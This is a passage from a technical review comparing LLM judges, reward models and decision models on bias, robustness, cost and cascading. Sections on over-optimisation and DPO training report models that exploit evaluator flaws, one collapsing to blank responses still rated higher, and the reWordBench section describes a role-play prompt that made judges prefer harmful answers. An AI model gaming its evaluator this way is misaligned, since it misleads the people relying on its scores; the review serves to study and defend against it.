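A judge that also writes responses may prefer its own. Huang and colleagues measured this self-preference on their legal benchmark by recording how often each evaluator chose its own response, then subtracting how often that response was labelled better. If a judge chose its own response in 60% of pairs and that response was labelled better in 52%, the self-preference would be 8 percentage points. Without the subtraction, a model that wrote better answers than its rivals would look biased for correctly choosing them.

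They conclude that self-preference was not a dominant source of noise in their benchmark. This is reassuring for legal tasks, but a language model proposed many of the labels. If that model and the judge shared a bias, it would raise both percentages and cancel out when one was subtracted from the other.

Judges may favour their own writing partly because it is easy for them to predict. Research reviewed in *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that judges prefer such text, which is said to have low perplexity. Writing by similar models also has low perplexity for the judge, so using a judge from the same model family as one of the competitors would be risky even if the judge wrote none of the responses.

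A reward model that only outputs scores has no text of its own to favour, but it can still favour the style of the models that wrote the preferred responses in its training data. That probably explains why OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model did so badly on mathematics.

### Language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues gave seven judges multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages, each with one right and one wrong answer. The judges were GPT-5.1, four open general models and two language models trained to judge. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest for European languages, lower for Asian ones and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps between languages were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and business. They probably reflect weaker ability in some languages more than a preference between them.

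Zhou and colleagues measured language preference by pairing an English answer with one in another language. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 75% when it is in French. The 10-point difference is a preference for English, because a judge that compared only content would do equally well in both cases.

The judges mostly favoured English answers to English questions, but their preferences varied widely when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse, a general-purpose multilingual model, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge, almost always favoured the language of the question. M-Prometheus's preference is hard to call a bias, since someone who asks a question in Portuguese usually wants the answer in Portuguese. The study has no human choices to compare this preference with.

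Perplexity explains only part of the effect. Its correlation with one judge's preferences was between −0.3 and −0.4, and that judge still favoured English over Chinese when both answers were equally predictable. GPT-5.1 saw each mixed-language pair in only one order, so its results on those pairs may include some position bias.

None of these judges was a reward model that only outputs scores. The performance of such models depends on the languages in their base model and preference data, as the gap between Skywork's two models on Chinese law suggests.

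### Rewording and irrelevant changes

A good evaluator should give the same verdict when both responses change in a way that doesn't affect their relative quality. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, made 28 kinds of change to RewardBench pairs, from extra spaces to misleading comments in code. They tested seven reward models that output scores and three language models trained to choose between responses. The table shows accuracy before and after some of the changes, in per cent:

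| Change | Skywork, 8 billion, scores | InternLM2, 20 billion, scores | Skywork-Critic, 70 billion, chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 93 → 92 |
| Typing errors | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Working code marked "bad", broken code "good" | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
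| Role-play prompt demanding harmful answers | 91 → 90 | 87 → 32 | 92 → 89 |

The mathematics row shows a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the smaller Skywork model's score by 22 points, so part of its original score came from recognising the box.

Neither type of model was reliably safer. The role-play prompt barely affected either Skywork model, but with that prompt InternLM2 preferred the harmful answer most of the time. Another language model trained to judge, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 91% to 8% on the same prompt. It may have treated the role-play as an instruction about which response to choose.

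The paraphrasing result is the most relevant to everyday use. Some of the 16-point drop may be legitimate, because Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the quality of some responses. The researchers checked only a small number by hand. Still, the drop seems too large to be explained by changes in quality alone.

Wu and colleagues didn't test a prompted general model, so their results can't be used to rank the two kinds of evaluator. A prompted judge is also sensitive to the wording of its instructions, a weakness that a score-only model doesn't have.

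### Why picking the highest score can backfire

A rare flaw in an evaluator matters much more in best-of-N sampling, which keeps only the highest-scoring response. In an invented example, 30% of responses are good, 68% are poor, and 2% are bad in a way that the evaluator scores above everything else. The system picks a good response when the N responses include at least one good one and none of the misleading ones. The probability is

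$$0.98^N - 0.68^N$$

| Responses generated (N) | Chance that the chosen one is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 32 | 52% |

Adding more responses at first improves the chance of including a good one, but later it mostly increases the chance of including a misleading one. This is called over-optimisation, and it can't be detected from the evaluator's average score, which keeps rising throughout.

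Frick and colleagues looked for this effect in real reward models. For each question, they drew N responses from the same language model, with N ranging from 1 to 32, let the reward model choose one, and checked whether it was correct. On MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems, many reward models over-optimised, and their choices were correct less often as N grew.

Length bias may be one reason. In their pairwise results on MBPP-Plus, always choosing the longer response picked the working program only 31% of the time. An evaluator that favours longer responses is therefore biased towards broken code, and a larger set of responses gives it longer programs to choose from. In the same test, InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the working program 44% of the time and Nemotron 49%, both worse than guessing.

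Frick and colleagues report both the highest point of each curve and its value at 32 responses. When the peak is higher, using fewer responses would have been better. Developers need some questions with checkable answers to find the peak, so this precaution is hard to apply to tone or style. Frick and colleagues drew no such curves for LLM judges.

### Training on different evaluators' preferences

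Training can exploit an evaluator's flaws even further, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores well. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) compared several sources of preferences. A small language model wrote responses, an evaluator chose between pairs of them, and DPO updated the language model. The cycle then repeated with new responses from the updated model.

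They measured how often the evaluator preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, and how the trained model's accuracy changed on seven tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the results for Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues with randomly chosen pairs, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives figures for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2B, in that order.

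| Source of preferences | Win rate by its own verdicts (%) | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, 0.4 billion | 73.7, 97.9, 78.9 | −11.5, −5.3, −12.4 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.1, 60.9, 73.6 | +0.2, +1.2, +0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 85.5, 85.1, 68.5 | +0.1, +0.5, +0.3 |

The DeBERTa model preferred the trained Qwen3's responses 98% of the time, although Qwen3 had become less capable. Qwen3's loss of capability was consistent across runs. Llama and Gemma lost more on average, but their losses varied so much between runs that a single collapse among each model's three runs could explain the average.

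One of the collapsed models, asked what naphthalene does, answered that an election hadn't been rigged. In another run, with a 7-billion-parameter safety reward model called Beaver, average response length fell from 206 characters to zero. Beaver still rated the trained model higher more than 70% of the time, even though blank responses, while inoffensive, are useless to users.

Training on a stronger evaluator's preferences sometimes still lowered accuracy. On UltraFeedback's general instructions, training on Skywork's preferences lowered average accuracy by 9 to 10 points for all three models, again with large differences between runs. Training on the DeBERTa model's preferences raised accuracy there by about a point and did no harm on the helpfulness dialogues. Training on the full GPT-5 model's preferences barely changed accuracy on UltraFeedback, but that may be because the model being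 trained, Qwen2.5 7B, used a learning rate one-fifth as high.

The study gives good evidence that a DeBERTa model is risky for training harmlessness, but only weak evidence for a general ranking of the three sources. Each evaluator graded the model it had helped to train, so the win rates aren't comparable between rows. Oh and colleagues also did not have people judge the responses.

### Remedies and how well they work

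**Debiased training data.** Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
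| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 |

Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon in the last column are clearly larger than the margin of error. The models had not scored flattery and lists too highly before the training, so it seems to have overcorrected for them. It makes sense to measure how much people prefer a feature before training a model to stop rewarding it.

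Training the reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced how often they chose padded answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. They chose answers with jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human rate. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9 points on average.

Debiasing may also reduce agreement with voters. That could be why Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, trained on data meant to counter such biases, did well on code but poorly on Arena votes.

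**Consistent scores for paraphrases.** Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. If s is the human rating, r the model's score and ỹ a paraphrase of response y to prompt x, the loss is

$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The second part is a penalty that grows when the response and its paraphrase get different scores, and α sets its weight. On ordinary chat, the penalty raised accuracy after all the reWordBench changes from 78.3% to 82.6%, while using the paraphrases only as extra training examples raised it to 80.8%. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the original pairs from 93.6% to 90.5%, though some of the earlier accuracy may have come from superficial patterns. On safety, it lowered accuracy even on the altered pairs, from 75.3% to 73.1%.

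When Wu and colleagues used the new reward model to choose among 64 responses, an LLM judge preferred its choices to those of a standard reward model. To check that the judge wasn't just favoring longer responses, they repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The new model still won 58% and 57% of the best-of-64 comparisons on two sets of prompts. A third test compared language models trained on each reward model's choices, and the one trained on the new model's choices won 52%. Each check used only 100 to 250 pairs, so the 52% could easily be due to chance.

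Matching lengths is a sensible check on an evaluation, but it throws away most of the data and doesn't change the evaluator. Balancing length in the training pairs, as Fein and colleagues did for short stories, addresses the source of the bias.

**Panels of judges.** Frick and colleagues combined several LLM judges and compared the panel with GPT-4o, the best single judge, on Arena votes. The panel scored 0.9 points higher with the Arena-Hard prompt and 1.4 points higher with the AlpacaEval prompt. Such small gains would be expected if the judges shared most of their biases, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between judges.

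Oh and colleagues also tried selecting prompts on which the language model was uncertain, then pairs with a large gap between the two responses. With the DeBERTa model on harmlessness, this cut the average loss of accuracy to between 0.4 and 2.1 points. But each cycle took 20 times as long, and on UltraFeedback the same method lowered Llama's average accuracy by 9.4 points, whereas random selection raised it by 1.1.

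## Cost, speed and using both together

A verdict from a small trained reward model can cost about a thousandth as much as one from a leading LLM judge, but someone has to pay for labels and training first. Whether that upfront cost is worthwhile depends mainly on how many verdicts the user needs. A third option is to use a cheap evaluator for the easy cases and pay for a better judge only for the rest.

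### What one verdict costs

Companies that host language models charge by the token, with one price for text that the model reads and a higher one for text that it writes. For an evaluator that needs k calls per verdict,

$$\text{cost} = k\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where t is the number of tokens read or written in each call and p the price per token. In September 2026 GPT-6 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Li and colleagues. A judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 therefore costs 2 cents, and judging both orders costs 4 cents. The same work costs about a seventh of a cent with GPT-4.1 mini. With the decision model Jev, which has no charge for output, it costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

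Providers bill reasoning as output tokens even when the user sees only a one-letter answer, so list prices are a poor guide to the final bill. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is cheaper per token than GPT-5.6 Luna, but in a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch it wrote nine times as many reasoning tokens on rating-scale questions. At list prices, the whole job cost 1.7 times as much with DeepSeek.

For a model on the user's own hardware, the cost depends on the amount of computation. To process a token, the network multiplies each of its weights by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so

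$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Suppose the message has 100 tokens and each response has 400. A DeBERTa-type model processes the message twice, once with each response, so it processes 1,000 tokens in total. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 0.4 billion parameters needs 0.8 trillion operations. An evaluator that processes the message once, together with both responses and 100 tokens of instructions, also processes 1,000 tokens.

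| Evaluator | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 0.4 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reward model, 8 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 16 |
| Decision model, 27 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 54 |
| LLM judge, 27 billion | 1,000 | 500 | 81 |
| The same judge, both orders | 2,000 | 1,000 | 162 |

The rule is rough because it leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which matters more in long texts, and because many large models use only part of their parameters for each token. But it shows that a model's size affects the amount of computation far more than writing does. Writing mostly adds time, because a model can read 1,000 tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

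A graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations a second could judge 125 pairs a second with the encoder, or 450,000 an hour. If the card rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), judging 1,000 pairs costs less than half a cent. The rent is the same when the card is idle, so the actual cost per pair depends on how busy the card is.

Speed matters most when a user is waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts specialised models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision and general language models at 0.5 to 5 seconds. Li and colleagues measured a median time of 0.15 seconds for Jev and 1.89 for GPT-6. The slowest 5% of requests took at least 0.24 seconds for Jev and 3.86 for GPT-6.

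### When training a small model pays for itself

The price of a call leaves out everything that happens before the first verdict. Let n be the number of labels, c the price of each, T the cost of training and testing, and p the running cost per verdict of the judge (J) or the small model (S). Training pays for itself after V verdicts:

$$V = \frac{nc + T}{p_J - p_S}$$

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs, a realistic number for a small project. Suppose that each label costs $2 and that training and testing cost another $1,500. Both prices are assumptions, and together they come to about $15,000. Allow $0.01 per 1,000 verdicts for running the small model, to cover some idle time. The judges' fees are those that Li and colleagues measured for single verdicts:

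| Judge replaced | Fee per 1,000 verdicts | Verdicts needed to recover $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | $12.18 | 1.2 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.89 | 2.6 million |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 39 million |
| Jev | $0.044 | 440 million |

A team that compares 1,000 pairs of responses once a month would need a century to recover the cost, even against GPT-6. Best-of-N sampling needs many more verdicts. If a service answers 10,000 requests a day and picks the best of 16 candidates each time by comparing the current winner with each remaining one, it needs 150,000 verdicts a day. It would recover the cost in about eight days against GPT-6, nine months against GPT-4.1 mini and eight years against Jev. Pan makes the same distinction when arguing for small reward models, noting that the cost of running the evaluator ends with training in RLHF but recurs with every request in a live service.

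A team that retrains its reward model on new labels twice a year has to reach 1.2 million verdicts every six months to break even, or about 6,800 a day. A prompted judge needs only a new prompt when the criterion changes, though someone should still label about 100 examples to check the new prompt.

The result is very different if a language model provides the labels. GPT-6 could label the same 6,766 pairs for about $82, and training would pay for itself after 130,000 verdicts. However, the small model would learn GPT-6's errors, and the provider's terms may forbid using the labels for training.

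The calculation assumes that both evaluators agree with people equally well. It also leaves out staff time, which could easily exceed the cost of the labels. For most teams, judges and decision models are now cheap enough that cost alone doesn't justify training a small model. The better reason to train one is that it predicts a particular group's preferences more accurately.

### Two decision models against three inexpensive judges

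In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch published the most direct comparison of decision models with LLM judges, and they added a second decision model in October. They tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider against three LLMs that their vendors sell as fast and low-priced: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five models received the same 5,003 response-criterion pairs, in nine panels drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels. The researchers did not tune the wording of the criteria or add examples.

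Jev answered everything for $0.063 in 29 seconds, and the Decider was slightly cheaper. Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev, Gemini 325 times and DeepSeek 66 times. These three judges took between 14 and 105 minutes, although they mostly handled more requests at once than Jev did. They cost more partly because they received one criterion per request, while the decision models read a whole rubric in one request. When the judges also read whole rubrics, Luna still cost 16 times as much as Jev, Gemini 182 times and DeepSeek 54 times.

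The table shows how often each evaluator exactly matched the human label. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others, where the data allow it.

| Panel | Jev (%) | Decider (%) | Best of the three judges (%) | Human raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers, yes or no | 81.0 | 80.3 | 79.2 | |
| Health chatbot replies, yes or no | 77.1 | 75.4 | 79.6 | |
| Language learners' essays | 13.4 | 47.1 | 29.8 | 51.4 |
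| Single chatbot turns | 56.2 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 48.6 | 41.1 | 56.9 | 64.9 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6 | 63.1 | 54.6 | |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 55.4 |
| Replies based on a fact | 62.0 | 60.6 | 65.6 | 61.7 |
| Replies based on a persona | 56.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 72.6 |

Choosing the best judge for each panel after seeing the results makes the judges look better than they are, so Rao and Callison-Burch also compared each decision model with each judge separately, which gives 27 comparisons. Jev was significantly worse in four and better in four, and the Decider was significantly worse in five and better in eight. With whole rubrics, Jev was significantly worse in three and the Decider in six. Many of the other comparisons were inconclusive because some panels are small (one has only 25 dialogues). The results support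 using a decision model in place of a low-priced judge, but they don't prove that the two are equally accurate.

The essay and HelpSteer2 panels need particular caution. Nearly half of the average human grades for the essays fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which penalised every judge that tended to grade low. On HelpSteer2, a program that gave every reply the same ratings would have scored 60.0%, more than Jev or any of the three judges. The Decider scored higher than that, but its training data included HelpSteer2 labels.

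Asking Jev for a position on a scale, instead of a choice among labelled options, significantly raised its accuracy on four of the seven rating-scale panels. On single chatbot turns, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 66.7%, higher than that of any of the three judges.

A large model can still be cheap to use. The Decider has 27 billion parameters, so by the rule above it needs about 68 times as much computation per token as a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder. It is cheap because it reads everything in one pass and generates no text, and because Perplexity charges little for it. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's size.

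Li and colleagues tested 21 open decision models, most of them with 26 to 31 billion parameters, on factual questions and response pairs. The Decider was among the best, at 89.0% against Jev's 88.3%. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 51.7% on RewardBench pairs, barely above guessing, although its short input limit may have lowered its score. Qwen3.8 27B scored 83.5% when used as a decision model without further training, and nine trained versions scored between 85.2% and 89.0%, which gives some idea of what training adds at a fixed size.

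### How a cascade works

In a cascade, a cheap evaluator judges every item and gives each verdict a confidence score. If the confidence is below a threshold, the item goes to a stronger judge, whose verdict replaces the first one. If 700 of 1,000 pairs reach the threshold, the user pays for 1,000 cheap verdicts and 300 expensive ones. If Jev costs $0.09 per 1,000 pairs to judge both orders and GPT-6 costs $12.18, the total is about $3.74, or 31% of the price of GPT-6 alone.

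Real savings are usually smaller, because pairs that are difficult for a cheap evaluator also tend to cost more to judge. If the first evaluator is so poor that nearly every pair has to go to the second, the user pays for both and saves nothing.

The effect on accuracy follows from one observation. The cascade and the stronger judge give the same verdict on every pair that reaches the stronger judge, so they can differ only on the pairs that the cheap evaluator keeps:

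$$A_{\text{cascade}} - A_{\text{strong}} = \text{share kept} \times (A_{\text{cheap, kept}} - A_{\text{strong, kept}})$$

Here A is accuracy. Suppose the cheap evaluator decides 70% of pairs itself, and the stronger judge would be right on 94% of those pairs. If the cheap evaluator is right on 95% of them, the cascade is 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the stronger judge alone. If it is right on only 92%, the cascade is 1.4 points less accurate.

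In 2024 Huang and colleagues proposed a cascade to address trained judges' weakness on unfamiliar material. A trained judge, either JudgeLM (7 billion parameters) or Auto-J (13 billion), evaluated the items first, and the half on which it was less confident went to GPT-4. The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the judge's probabilities favoured a few possible words at each step of its output. They subtracted the same measure for its base model so that the result reflected what the judge had learned in training.

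Averaged over four tests, JudgeLM's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.5% and Auto-J's from 69.1% to 77.2%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Huang and colleagues describe this as matching GPT-4 at half the API cost, which is fair if a loss of about 1.5 points is acceptable. The figure excludes the cost of running two local models on every item. Their method also ranks all the items by confidence before sending half of them to GPT-4, so a live service would need a fixed confidence threshold instead.

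### Why the 2026 cascades gained so little

Rao and Callison-Burch set a harder test by asking whether a cascade could beat the best single evaluator on a panel, including the decision model itself. With the low-priced judges as the second stage, cascades that started with Jev gained at most 2.7 points and those that started with the Decider at most 1.7, even when the researchers picked the threshold with hindsight. When they chose thresholds on half the items and tested them on the other half, the Jev cascades fell behind the best single evaluator on six of the nine panels.

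Both studies found that cascades save money. In the later one, a cascade that started with Jev could match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on seven of the nine panels. That number fell to four when the judges read whole rubrics, which made the judges cheaper. Huang and colleagues were satisfied with keeping most of GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 was about nine points better than the first stage in their tests, but in the later study the second stage was often hardly better than the first.

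The LLM judges also repeated most of Jev's confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven rating-scale panels, 84 in all, and checked the three LLM judges' answers. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%, based on how often each judge gives the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. This baseline is high because it already accounts for shared habits, so a general tendency to grade low doesn't explain the difference. For the Decider's confident errors, 86.5% of the judges' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, against an expected 47.9%.

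A cascade keeps these confident errors. Sending them to a second judge would rarely have helped, since more expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. Combining the evaluators' verdicts instead of cascading them didn't significantly beat the best single evaluator either.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on panels with several raters were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. A careful reader could have sided with Jev and the judges on many of these. The judges may also share an influence from training. The code for training the Decider used a model from Luna's family to label artificial examples, and Jev's training data are secret. Rao and Callison-Burch could not separate these explanations. Either way, the practical advice for a buyer is to check on labelled examples whether the second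 judge is right where the first is wrong.

### When a stronger second judge helps

Li and colleagues got better results with GPT-6 as the second stage. They fixed the confidence threshold at 0.9 in advance and tested the cascade on 1,610 new pairs. The cascade sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 and scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's fee. On the JudgeBench pairs, where most answers need working out, it sent 65% to GPT-6, scored 0.7 points lower than GPT-6 alone and saved a third of the fee.

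Much of the difference from the rubric study comes from the material being judged. Jev trailed GPT-6 by 14 points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, both of which a judge can solve by reasoning. GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that Jev got wrong. Reasoning helps less in deciding whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4, especially when the human raters followed conventions that the rubric doesn't mention.

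A later live test used 570 pairs from two sets on which Jev was weak. Jev's accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 90.2% for GPT-6. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent it 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the fee.

A small reward model can also assess pairs of responses first and send those it is uncertain about to a language model judge. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters that reads both responses together, and used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the judge. Their uncertainty measure starts at 1 and rises as a pair becomes less like the training data, regardless of how close the two responses are. They reason that a better judge can help with unfamiliar material, whereas people may disagree about close calls.

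| Evaluator | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3 | 68.0 |
| Cascade, about 43% of pairs sent by uncertainty | 91.6 | 81.9 |
| The same number sent at random | 89.1 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 92.3 | 88.1 |

Choosing which pairs to send to the judge by uncertainty scored 2.5 and 4.8 points higher than choosing them at random. This comparison is the important one because any call to a better judge should help. On RewardBench, the cascade took 609 seconds, against 1,113 when every pair went to the judge. Sending pairs at random was faster, at 541 seconds, probably because the uncertain pairs are harder and take the judge longer. When Xu and colleagues used the cascade as the reward in reinforcement learning, sending 18% of comparisons to the judge raised the trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard only from 28.1% to 29.8%.

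A standard reward model's score gap is a riskier measure of confidence. Li and colleagues used Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a first stage and accepted its choice when the two scores differed by at least 4 points, which corresponds to a 98% probability of being right under the Bradley–Terry formula. On RewardBench, the cascade was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 and cost 22% as much. On JudgeBench, it was 6.7 percentage points less accurate, though Skywork's model decided only a third of the pairs. By the accuracy formula above, Skywork's model was therefore about 20 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 on those pairs, so it was right on at most about 80% of them. PairRM, an older and much smaller model, had to send every pair on to meet the accuracy target.

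A confidence threshold can't catch errors that the first stage makes with high confidence. When Li and colleagues asked judges to spot made-up facts in general answers without reference material, Jev was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. GPT-5.4 did little better, at 56.0% with an average confidence of 0.96.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold varies with the material, so users have to set it on their own labelled items. They can run both evaluators on those items and pick the lowest threshold at which the cascade loses no more than, say, two points, but this is unreliable with about 100 labels. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a cascade using a threshold chosen this way lost more than two points on the remaining data 40% to 50% of the time.

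A stricter rule allows for the small sample. For each labelled item, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The user accepts a threshold only if

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where d̄ is the average of d, s its standard deviation and n the number of items. Suppose that in 100 items the cascade loses two that the stronger judge gets right and wins none. The average loss is exactly two points, which the obvious method would accept. But s is about 0.14, so the left side is −0.043 and the stricter rule rejects the threshold. In the same simulations, it cut the risk of a loss above two points to about 5%.

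A cascade improves typical speed more than worst-case speed. In a live run on 510 pairs, the median time fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27. Pairs that went to GPT-6 took 2.50 seconds, because both evaluators had to run.

### Privacy and repeatable results

A team that uses a hosted judge sends its users' messages to another company. Huang and colleagues give this as a main reason for developing trained judges that people can run themselves. Teams can avoid the problem with either kind of evaluator, since many general models have downloadable weights, and so does the Decider. But a model's size affects who can run it. At two bytes per parameter, a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder takes up 0.8 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes and needs a data-centre graphics card or something close to it.

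Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the requests in their study may later return different verdicts, since most used model names that don't specify a version. An intermediary service spread the DeepSeek requests on rating-scale panels over 11 providers. Verdicts can also vary between repeated requests without any update, and not only with LLM judges. Over five runs on the chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once. The Decider, which has a fixed version number, gave identical answers in two runs a few minutes apart.

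A downloaded reward model's weights don't change, so it can score this year's chatbot and last year's on the same scale. Scores can still vary slightly with hardware and software. When Li and colleagues rescored 40 responses with Skywork's model on a different graphics card, scores moved by up to 0.19, enough to reverse the ranking of two responses with very close scores.

A reward model with fixed weights keeps applying the standard it learned from its training data, even as people's expectations rise. A team can check any evaluator by keeping a few hundred labelled pairs and rerunning them whenever the model, the prompt or the provider changes. It also needs to add new labels from time to time, because the old ones only show whether the evaluator matches people's preferences at the time of labelling.
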